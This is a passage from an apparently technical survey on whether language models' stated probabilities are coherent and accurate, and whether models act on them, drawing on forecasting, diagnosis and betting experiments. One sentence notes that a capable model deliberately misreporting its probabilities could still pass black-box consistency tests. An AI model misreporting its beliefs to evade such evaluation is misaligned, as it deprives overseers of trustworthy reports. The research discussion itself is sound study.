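The nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, beats the incoherent pair in both cases. The other two coherent pairs keep one of the original numbers and correct the other, and each does worse than the incoherent pair in one case. A coherent pair is certain to do better only if its probability for A is between about 0.547 and 0.552.

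The guaranteed gain is also small. If the two probabilities add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each lowers the total error by d²/2, which here is 0.005. Keeping the more accurate probability and adjusting only the other can lower the error much more, but the theorem doesn't show which one is more accurate.

### The same arguments for updating

Philosophers have given similar arguments for updating by Bayes' rule. In *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006), Hilary Greaves and David Wallace consider an agent that decides, before the evidence arrives, which probabilities it will adopt after each thing it might learn. They prove that planning to follow Bayes' rule gives the highest expected accuracy, calculated with the agent's prior probabilities. The proof assumes that those prior probabilities are coherent and that the agent will learn exactly one item from a known list. It also assumes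 a strictly proper measure of accuracy, under which an agent always expects its own probabilities to score better than any others.

The theorem is about an agent's expected score, which is calculated from the agent's own likelihoods, so it doesn't help when those likelihoods are wrong. In the patient example, the model's likelihoods imply that 26% of patients have the finding, and that answering 0.60 instead of 0.31 for each of them worsens the expected Brier score by 0.085, or by 0.022 averaged over all patients. But if only 5% of healthy people show the finding, instead of the model's 20%, then 12.5% of patients have it, and answering 0.31 is worse by 0.014 averaged over all patients.

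R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2020), avoid relying on the agent's expectations. For each possible state of the world, they add the error of the agent's prior probabilities to the error of the posterior its updating plan would produce. If the plan departs from Bayes' rule, some other combination of prior probabilities and plan has a lower total in every case. They too assume a known list of possible evidence and a strictly proper measure of error. The better combination may have different prior probabilities.

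Before the test, the model's 0.10, 0.80 and 0.20 give probabilities to the four combinations of disease and finding. Suppose the model answers 0.60 if the finding is present and follows Bayes' rule if it is absent. The table adds up the squared errors of all its probabilities before and after the test. It does the same for a coherent alternative, with a prior of 0.16, likelihoods of 0.875 and 0.143, and a posterior of 0.54:

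| Patient | Model's own answers (posterior 0.60) | Coherent alternative (posterior 0.54) | Same prior and likelihoods (posterior 0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with the finding | 1.718 | 1.699 | 2.356 |
| Healthy, with the finding | 1.918 | 1.893 | 1.387 |
| Ill, without the finding | 3.411 | 3.406 | 3.411 |
| Healthy, without the finding | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.119 |

The alternative, which keeps the posterior close to 0.60 and adjusts the other numbers to fit, has a lower error than the model's own answers in all four cases. Keeping the prior and likelihoods and answering 0.31 gives a much higher error than the model's own answers when a patient with the finding is ill. So an argument for Bayes' rule gives no special support to the computed posterior.

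### Coherence and correspondence in human judgement

Psychologists have had a related dispute about human judgement. Kenneth Hammond, in *Human Judgment and Social Policy* (1996), distinguished the coherence of judgements from their correspondence, or how well they match the facts. Researchers who tested coherence tended to think poorly of human judgement, while those who tested correspondence often thought better of it. A weather forecaster who breaks the rules of probability in a laboratory puzzle may still give well-calibrated forecasts of rain.

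Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), looked for evidence that incoherent judgements and preferences leave people worse off, and found very little. They argued that a strategy should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it. One reason for the lack of evidence may be that a Dutch book requires someone to offer all the bets, and a person can refuse to continue after losing a few times.

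This reply applies only partly to language models, because an automated opponent can ask a model thousands of questions and search the answers for a profitable combination, which nobody can do to a person. The lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful also doesn't show that incoherent judgements are accurate. Forecasts with known outcomes can test their accuracy directly.

### Whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate

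We can expect coherence and accuracy to be correlated, because accurate probabilities can't be very incoherent. If a model's probabilities for A and not-A are each within 0.05 of the truth, they must add up to between 0.90 and 1.10. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, as *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* points out.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the correlation for forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. From these they built groups of logically related questions for ten consistency checks, and the forecasters answered each question separately. The researchers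 measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a simulated prediction market, then compared it with each forecaster's Brier score. The table shows the correlations for some of the checks, where a positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
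| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check in the top row is the closest to Bayes' rule, which follows from writing the probability of "A and B" as both P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B). It may be the most informative check because a forecaster can't pass it by guessing cautiously. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the checks in the last two rows before the total but fails the top one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

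More capable models might simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on a test of college-level knowledge and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Consistency predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than general knowledge did. But the sample of forecasters was small, and they left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5.

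A correlation across forecasters doesn't show which of two conflicting probabilities from the same model to use, and neither does Imran and colleagues' comparison of larger and smaller models.

### Confidence that is coherent because it is extreme

The correlation can also reverse when one compares methods of eliciting probabilities. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured how confident a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model was in its answers to factual questions, using stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated sampling (16 answers per question).

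Sampling was the most accurate of the three, with a calibration error of 0.251, against 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for token probabilities. When the researchers used each method's confidence to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, sampling succeeded 82.5% of the time, stated confidence 55.9% and token probabilities 59.6%.

Yet sampling did worse on some tests of coherence. One test used questions with two steps, such as where the director of *Fight Club* was born. The researchers asked the full question, then supplied the answer to the first step and asked only the last. They reasoned that the model should be at least as confident about this easier question. Its confidence was lower on 31% of questions with sampling, compared with 4.9% for stated confidence. Stated confidence passed so often because it was nearly always close to 100%, so it had little room to differ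 between the two questions. It failed badly on another test, which checked whether the model's confidence in all the different answers to a question added up to 100%. Sampling passes that test automatically, because its confidence in each answer is that answer's share of the same 16 responses.

Some of the 31% may not be incoherent. A model that wrongly identifies Steven Spielberg as the director of *Fight Club* might answer Cincinnati with high confidence. When the prompt names David Fincher as the director, the model might split its answers between Denver and some other city. Its confidence then falls because it has new information, which can also lower a coherent agent's confidence. Sampling noise may account for other cases, since two shares based on 16 answers each can easily differ by chance.

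Matta and colleagues conclude that calibration and coherence are separate properties and that common ways of improving calibration leave incoherence unchanged, but their results are more mixed. One of their measures of incoherence compares a model's confidence in a two-step answer with the product of its confidence in each step. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut incoherence on this measure by 41% and calibration error by 22%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training on human feedback had slightly better calibration than the version without it, but 15% more incoherence on the same measure.

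### Which number is wrong when two disagree

Real outcomes show the accuracy of a single forecast only roughly. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore used invented cases with exact answers to find out which of two conflicting numbers was wrong. In one case, the question is whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt contains reports from several newspapers along with how often each was right in the past. Seven recent models gave a probability of closure directly. In separate prompts, they also gave the probability that one newspaper was careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper was careful and if it was careless. A second figure for the closure follows from these answers by the law of total probability, the rule that also supplies the denominator in Bayes' rule. With the correct numbers, it is:

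0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Within every model, the direct answer tended to be further from the truth when it disagreed more with the computed one, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is expected, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a user can still use the disagreement to find doubtful answers without knowing any outcomes.

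A large gap between the two figures did not show which was more accurate. Potash looked at the cases where they differed by more than 0.5 in log odds, which is about 12 percentage points near the middle of the scale. The computed figure was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50% for Grok 4.7, 38% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. These percentages come from only 16 to 32 cases per model. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had two and four such cases out of 130, too few to compare.

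For each model, the computed figure was closer than the direct answer in 39% to 49% of all cases. Replacing every direct answer with a computed one would therefore usually have made the answers slightly worse, although it reduced the average error a little for three of the seven models. DeepSeek's problems were mostly in its estimates of hidden facts, such as whether a newspaper was careful. Many of the prompts described reliability only in words such as "usually", so some of the measured error reflects how a model turned those words into numbers.

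Asking the same question in different words can show whether a model's inconsistencies are random or persistent. GLM 5.3 and Gemini were inconsistent equally often on average, but GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of them. Gemini's tended to stay the same, so averaging would only measure them more precisely.

### Proving an error without any outcomes

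Sometimes incoherence does show the direction of an error. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, a statement might follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither.

Each item has exactly one correct label out of three, so the probabilities Jev gives to "the label is X" should average one third over all three labels. They averaged 0.380, so Jev's probabilities on these questions are too high on average, and we can tell this without knowing the correct labels. Subtracting the excess of 0.047 from every answer would be certain to lower Jev's Brier score on these questions, but only by 0.047², or about 0.002. The average doesn't show which labels were too high on a particular item.

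Jev was much more coherent than Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that the researchers ran without reasoning mode. The researchers asked both models whether each label was right and, separately, whether it was not right. The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.293 for Qwen when the researchers read its token probabilities and 0.122 when it stated numbers. With token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

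Jev was also somewhat more accurate. The label it rated highest was correct for 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for the label to which Qwen gave the highest token probability. But two models are too few to establish a relationship between coherence and accuracy, and Li and colleagues don't claim one. They point out that a system could pass all of their tests by giving the same uninformative probabilities for every item.

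### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

If incoherence caused inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Their program asked the model for forecasts on several related questions and treated the answers as market prices. It then calculated the consistent prices a trader would use to profit from the inconsistency, and returned the price for the original question as the new forecast. If the model gave A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5, the new forecast for A would be about 0.55. Repeating the process up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the check the program used, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

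*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with a newer model. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast answers to 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, another model wrote related ones, including its negation, alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, and versions with higher or lower thresholds. GPT-5.1 forecast each of these separately.

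In the researchers' example of a repair, a model gives a candidate a 0.40 probability of winning an election by at least one percentage point and a 0.50 probability of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent answer is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, less accurate. The total squared distance from the truth still falls from 0.040 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more. The dominance theorem applies only to this total, so it doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer to the question a user asked.

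The reported scores for questions and their negations show the same thing on real events. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. The squared gap between its forecast for a question and 1 minus its forecast for the negation averaged 0.047. Using the average of those two probabilities as the forecast would give a score of about 0.152, which is the mean of the two old scores minus a quarter of the average squared gap. The forecasts for the negations would improve, but those for the original questions would be about as accurate as before.

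Yuan and colleagues repaired the forecasts using all the related questions at once, and compared this with other methods. They also trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on earlier questions with known outcomes. It read GPT-5.1's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and its training rewarded accuracy, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score on the original questions and two kinds of inconsistency, with negative numbers meaning an improvement:

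| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the numbers without seeing its earlier reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises its forecasts after seeing the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
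| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, with no reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

Coherence and accuracy did not always improve together. When GPT-5.1 had to reconcile its probabilities without seeing its earlier reasoning, it became perfectly coherent by these checks but less accurate. It became more accurate when it could reread that reasoning, though it stayed almost as incoherent as before. Removing the reward for coherence from the trained model's training did not significantly change its accuracy.

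The reasoning seems to have mattered most. The numbers 0.40 and 0.50 don't show which forecast is better, but the reasoning behind one may include a recent poll that the other left out. Learning from past outcomes doesn't fully explain the gain, because the version without the reasoning had the same training and improved only about as much as the nearest coherent set. Related questions may not have been needed. When the researchers gave the trained model ten forecasts for the same question, with their reasoning, its score still improved by 8.9%.

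Training the model with no reward for coherence also reduced one kind of inconsistency by about half and the other by more than a third. Andrews cites a similar result from 2025, where training a model on the outcomes of forecasts made it more consistent on the checks by Paleka and colleagues. Improving accuracy seems to make forecasts more coherent, which could explain much of the correlation between coherence and accuracy across forecasters even if enforcing coherence did little for accuracy.

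### What a coherence penalty leaves undetermined

Andrews proposes training models with the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty. The advantage over a list of separate checks is that, by de Finetti's theorem, if the penalty is zero for a set of answers, no other test of coherence can find a fault in them. A developer could calculate the penalty quickly and without knowing any outcomes, so it could be applied to questions about events decades away.

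The penalty is zero for every coherent set of probabilities. A model that gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A could remove it by changing to 0.55 and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.50, or 0 and 1. In the patient example, a lower posterior or a higher prior would remove this kind of penalty equally well. The rest of a model's training determines which of these it ends up with. Andrews therefore recommends the penalty only as an addition to training on outcomes or human feedback. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better.

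The penalty could still help with errors that have nothing to do with evidence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against models' forecasts about stock returns, and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Such details shouldn't change a forecast. When they do, a user can average the forecasts from several prompts with different details, without deciding whether a stated or a computed probability is better.

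## Decisions and bets: whether models act on the probabilities they state

The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent will bet at its own probabilities. A language model may not do so, and it may not use the probability it states when it chooses a treatment. Whether it acts on that probability is a separate question from whether the probability is accurate.

### Good decisions alongside a poor number

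Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of having a disease. In separate conversations, it also decides which of them to treat:

| Model's decision | Patients | Patients who are ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Do not treat | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The stated probability of 0.30 is well calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the patients the model chose to treat are three times as likely to be ill as the others, so its choices depend on something that the 0.30 doesn't reflect. Someone who saw only the decisions might trust the model's probabilities more than is warranted. A doctor who saw both the probabilities and the decisions could do better than either by using 0.50 for the treated patients and 0.17 for the rest, which lowers the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.183.

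The opposite can also happen. A model might state an accurate probability and then choose as if it had never done so.

### What an action reveals about the patient

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test of whether models act on the probabilities they state. They describe a patient to the model and ask for a probability, then give the same description in a new conversation and ask for a decision. Using separate conversations avoids an effect seen in experiments with people, where stating a belief can change the choice that follows.

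Their first condition is sufficiency. Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action should tell an observer nothing more about who is ill. With p for the stated probability, A for the action and θ for the true state (ill or healthy):

P(θ | p, A) = P(θ | p)

This condition fails for the 100 patients, since the left side is 0.50 for treated patients and the right side is 0.30. If the stated probability were the only thing about a patient that affected the model's choice, all 100 would have had the same chance of treatment, and the ill would not have been treated more often than the others.

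An agent can meet the condition without being perfectly rational. It may choose partly at random, dislike risk or give small probabilities too much weight. The researchers also don't need to know its utilities, the values it places on each combination of action and true state. They assume only that these values don't depend on anything else about the patient. Without that assumption, one could explain any set of choices by supposing that the model prefers to treat the patients it treats.

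A model's diagnoses can reveal more about who is ill than its stated probabilities do, even if the model isn't hiding anything. This could happen if the model understates older patients' risk of heart disease but diagnoses them more readily because it treats a missed case as worse for them. Random variation in its answers is a simpler explanation. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. A model that gave a patient 0.30 in one conversation could easily have given 0.40 in the conversation where it made its decision.

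### Whether actions change with the probability

An agent that states random numbers and acts at random meets the sufficiency condition, because random actions carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, monotonicity, which requires the model's actions to shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises.

With two actions, this means that the share of patients the model treats must never fall as the probability rises (or must never rise, as explained below). Their experiments have three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. Deferral can become more common and then less common as the probability rises, so the researchers can't require the share of each action to only rise or only fall. Instead, they give each action a value d between 0 and 1 for how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when healthy. The average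 of d over the model's actions must rise with the stated probability.

For example, let d be 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If a model rules the disease out for 80% of low-probability patients and defers on the other 20%, the average d is 0.10. If it rules out 30% of the next group, defers on 50% and diagnoses 20%, the average d is 0.45, so the condition holds for these two groups.

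Nobody knows the model's real values of d, so a program searches for the ones that make the smallest increase between neighbouring groups as large as possible. This makes the test lenient enough to pass a model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability rose, because the search would give diagnosis the lowest value. The condition can therefore show that the model's actions vary with its stated probability, but not that they vary in a sensible direction.

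Yamin and colleagues prove that a black-box test, which uses only a model's outputs, can establish no more than these two conditions unless the model's utilities are known. If both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent that really held the stated probabilities would produce exactly the same pattern of probabilities, actions and outcomes. No further analysis of those data could then show that the model doesn't act on the probabilities it states. A capable model that deliberately misreported its probabilities could still pass.

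### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models had to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real health data, and the other two used probability models built by an expert in paediatrics. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers ran each case five times.

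A statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 pairings of model and task. To measure how much information the actions added, the researchers trained a program to predict the true state from the stated probability, then trained it again with the model's action as a second input. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error. In the example of the 100 patients, the reduction would be 13%.

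| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairings, so the unanimous rejection is a poor measure of how much information the probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is true on average, but not for heart disease, where DeepSeek-R1's actions revealed more than Llama's.

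Recalibrating the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, which replaces them with observed frequencies without reversing their order, did not restore sufficiency. The measured violation grew in 15 of the 16 pairings. Recalibration can't help with patients like the 100 in the example, because everyone who had 0.30 before still shares a single number afterwards. Isotonic regression can also give the same new number to patients who previously had 0.25 and 0.35, which discards a distinction the model had made and may be why the violations grew.

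The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 pairings, actions shifted strictly in one direction as the stated probability rose. In six others, the results were compatible with no shift between some neighbouring groups. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity, by a small margin. So these models' stated probabilities are usually related to their actions, but don't capture everything the actions depend on.

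In another check, the researchers told each model that its probabilities would be scored by squared error, which shouldn't change a sincere estimate. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed by about 0.22, more than twice its usual variation.

### Probabilities that should average out

Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence, using the law of iterated expectation. Under this law, the probability of a hypothesis now must equal the average of the probabilities one might have after learning something further, weighted by how probable each result is. In the example from earlier sections, a patient has a 0.10 probability of disease and a 0.26 probability of showing the finding. Bayes' rule gives 0.31 if the finding is present and 0.027 if it is absent:

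0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.10

If the model outputs 0.60 when the finding is present, its probability after the test averages 0.176. An agent can't coherently give 0.10 now while expecting that average later.

Updates that follow Bayes' rule always satisfy the law, but two wrong updates can satisfy it too. A model that answered 0.20 with the finding and 0.065 without it would also average 0.10. Checking the law is therefore a weaker test than comparing each stated posterior with the computed one.

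In the experiment, the further information was an attribute of the patient missing from the first prompt. The models gave a probability of the condition without knowing the attribute, a probability for each of the attribute's possible values, and a probability of the condition given each value. Their errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the most coherent, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

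The two kinds of test disagreed, which suggests that a stated posterior can break Bayes' rule and still summarise most of what a model acts on. If incoherence prevented a probability from guiding decisions, the tests should have agreed. However, four models are too few to rule out a link between coherence and usefulness, and the strongest evidence for one comes from the diabetes experiment by Pal and colleagues, which measured diagnoses instead of choices.

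### Bets against a prediction market

Pal and colleagues tested actions more directly by telling models what each choice would pay. They used 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended and had at least 100 forecasters each. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The models first gave a probability, either as a stated number or through token probabilities. A separate prompt then gave them the forecasters' probability as a market price and $100 to bet.

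The prompt gave the model one of two goals. With linear utility, the aim is to have as much money as possible on average, so the best bet is the whole $100 on whichever side is underpriced. With logarithmic utility, losing nearly everything is very bad, and the best bet is smaller. If p is the probability of Yes, m is its price and p is higher than m, the right share to bet is:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

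With a price of 0.454 and a probability of 0.554, this gives 0.183, or $18.30 on Yes.

The models often bet differently from what their probabilities implied. With logarithmic utility, most models were further from the best bet than if they had never bet. Pal and colleagues also ran a check that ignored the amount of each bet, since a model might choose the right side but the wrong amount. In this check, the models chose the side their probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually chose the other side.

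Part of the mismatch between models' stated probabilities and their bets may come from noise. If a model gives a probability of 0.46 in one conversation and 0.45 in the next, its best bet at a price of 0.454 switches from Yes to No, and with linear utility it should move the whole $100. The price is also evidence, so a forecaster who sees it should probably move towards it. But a forecaster who moves only part of the way, say from 0.70 to 0.55, should still bet on Yes.

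The GPT models' bets matched their probabilities less than half the time, which noise can't explain because random bets would match about half the time. These models may have bet on the more probable outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model gives Yes a probability of 0.80 and the price of Yes is 0.90, Yes will probably happen, but No is the better bet. Pal and colleagues had checked that most models could bet correctly on a fair coin, but that check can't detect this mistake because neither side is more probable.

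The models' bets were at least consistent, since the directions they chose with linear and logarithmic utility correlated at about 85% to 90%. So the models seem to have had a stable way of choosing sides that their stated probabilities did not capture.

Pal and colleagues then compared betting consistency with accuracy and calibration, which they measured on 127 other questions with known answers. Across the four combinations of utility and elicitation method, betting consistency had a rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.64 with accuracy and −0.46 to 0.25 with calibration. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so none of these results establishes a relationship. A good calibration score gives a user little reason to expect that a model will bet according to the probabilities it states.

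### Answers that a user challenges

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues had a user dispute the model's answer, for example by telling it the answer was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The researchers sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. A correlation of 1 means the share rose with every band.

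With token probabilities, the average consistency score over four sets of questions was 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was the most accurate of the seven models on all four sets, so accuracy again did not predict consistency.

Changing how confidence was measured could reverse the result. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities, which would mean it gave up its most confident answers most readily. It scored 0.64 when they used repeated sampling instead. At least one of these measures is therefore a poor guide to what the model acted on. Telling Llama to keep confident answers and be flexible about doubtful ones raised its average score with sampling from 0.59 to 0.75.

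### Penalties for wrong answers

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted λ points for a wrong answer. A model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10.

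The models answered nearly everything, even with penalties of up to 100 points. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then had a program make the decision by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5 nano's from −0.69 to almost zero.

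But a model that never answered would have scored zero, better than every model in either condition. Much of the gain could therefore have come from answering less often. The stated confidence was also far too high on these questions. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence averaged 0.91, with a calibration error of 0.84, so even a program that followed the rule perfectly would let many wrong answers through. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model it tested was overconfident about completing tasks, although most predicted their successes better than chance.

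These failures don't contradict the mostly favourable monotonicity results of Yamin and colleagues. Their test allows any threshold, as long as the model's actions shift consistently with its probability. Wang and colleagues required the threshold to move with the penalty. A model that abstained only when its probability was below 0.10, whatever the penalty, could pass the first test but would fail the second.

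In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models gave an answer and a confidence, then chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. Their stated confidence tracked that choice more closely than it tracked whether the answer was correct, so the fact that a model acts on its stated confidence is not evidence that the confidence is accurate.

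### Equivalent choices in newer models

The models in these experiments are old by late-2026 standards, and even GPT-5, which Yamin and colleagues tested, has had several successors. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra, on kidney disease, the social game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments.

The model received the same choice in three forms. In the first, it was to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 33.3%. In the second, missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, it could take a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. These are all the same decision for an agent that maximises its average score.

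The wording affected weaker models' choices, and they often needed a higher probability before accepting the bet. This could be risk aversion rather than an error, but a user still can't predict the choice from the probability and the payoffs alone. The effect of wording largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to those in the instructions.

Smolin and Wilder also ran their own test of sufficiency, using the single number they had inferred from all 16 of a model's replies about a case instead of one stated probability. They measured how much each decision revealed about the outcome beyond what that number showed, relative to how common the outcome was. In the example of the 100 patients, this measure would be 27%. For highly capable models, it averaged less than 5%.

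The inferred number combines many replies, so it is less noisy than a single answer. This suggests that noise accounts for some of the violations that Yamin and colleagues found, although the tasks and most of the models were different. The number is also inferred partly from the decision being tested, which may make the remaining violation look smaller. A user who needs a probability that matches a strong model's decisions could ask for it several times, in several forms, and combine the replies.

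Reasoning may also help a model act on the information it has. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network to read a model's estimate of its position in a simple maze. They found that reasoning made the model's moves fit that estimate better but did not make the estimate more precise.

### Whether to call the number a belief

Some people object to calling a model's probability its belief. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* retells a talk on medical decisions by language models that never gets past this objection. The speaker offers to replace "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representations", and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors". Someone in the audience objects to each term, arguing that a model has no experiences, feelings or intentions.

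The speaker mainly replies that human beliefs have many of the same problems. The probabilities people report depend on how a researcher asks, often break the axioms, and don't always explain what people do. In the comments, Hullman adds that "belief" is the conventional term for an agent's probability distribution in a decision problem, and that nobody objects when theorists apply it to idealised agents. She doesn't recommend using it casually and doubts that language models have human-like feelings. One reader answers that the word will lead the public to think of a model as a person, whatever specialists mean by it. Another suggests stating at the start that the terms come from research on people and mean something different here.

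Bryan Wilder, a co-author of the studies with Yamin and with Smolin, defends the word "belief" in an essay on whether language models have beliefs. He thinks the word is useful if knowing an agent's beliefs and goals helps predict what the agent will do next. Many predictable systems have no beliefs, so he also requires, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the prediction work by treating the agent as at least somewhat rational. He argues that some standard of rationality is unavoidable because strange enough beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour.

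These positions conflict less than they seem to. The objectors are mostly concerned with consciousness and with how the public will understand the word "belief", while Wilder makes a claim about prediction. The tests of sufficiency and monotonicity work the same way with "stated probability" in place of "belief". The word "belief" adds the claim that one number underlies many different replies and choices. Smolin and Wilder's results support that claim for strong models making single decisions. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

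Wilder also leaves open what would hold the belief, which could be the trained network, the network with a particular set of instructions, or a single conversation. If a model gives a patient a probability of 0.30 in one conversation and acts as if it were 0.50 in another, one could describe this as an incoherent belief or as two conversations with different beliefs. In the experiments by Smolin and Wilder, probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same written reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. Asking for the probability in the conversation where the model made the decision is therefore a better way to find the one behind that decision, although the model may then give a number that fits the decision it has already made.

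## Inside the network: what models represent and what training changes

A model's stated posterior may be poor because the network never computed anything better, or because it did but the information didn't reach the answer. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from outputs alone, but if they have the model's weights, they can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes a prompt.

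### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to those activations. To build one for the patient example, a researcher would run the model on several thousand patient records with known diagnoses, save the activations at the last token of each prompt, and search for weights that predict the diagnosis. With h for the list of activations, w for the weights and b for a constant:

log odds of disease = w · h + b

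The product w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The probe is a logistic regression, the discriminative classifier that Ng and Jordan studied, with activations in place of medical findings. Training the probe doesn't change the network. The probe outputs a decoded probability, which can differ from both the stated 0.60 and the computed 0.31.

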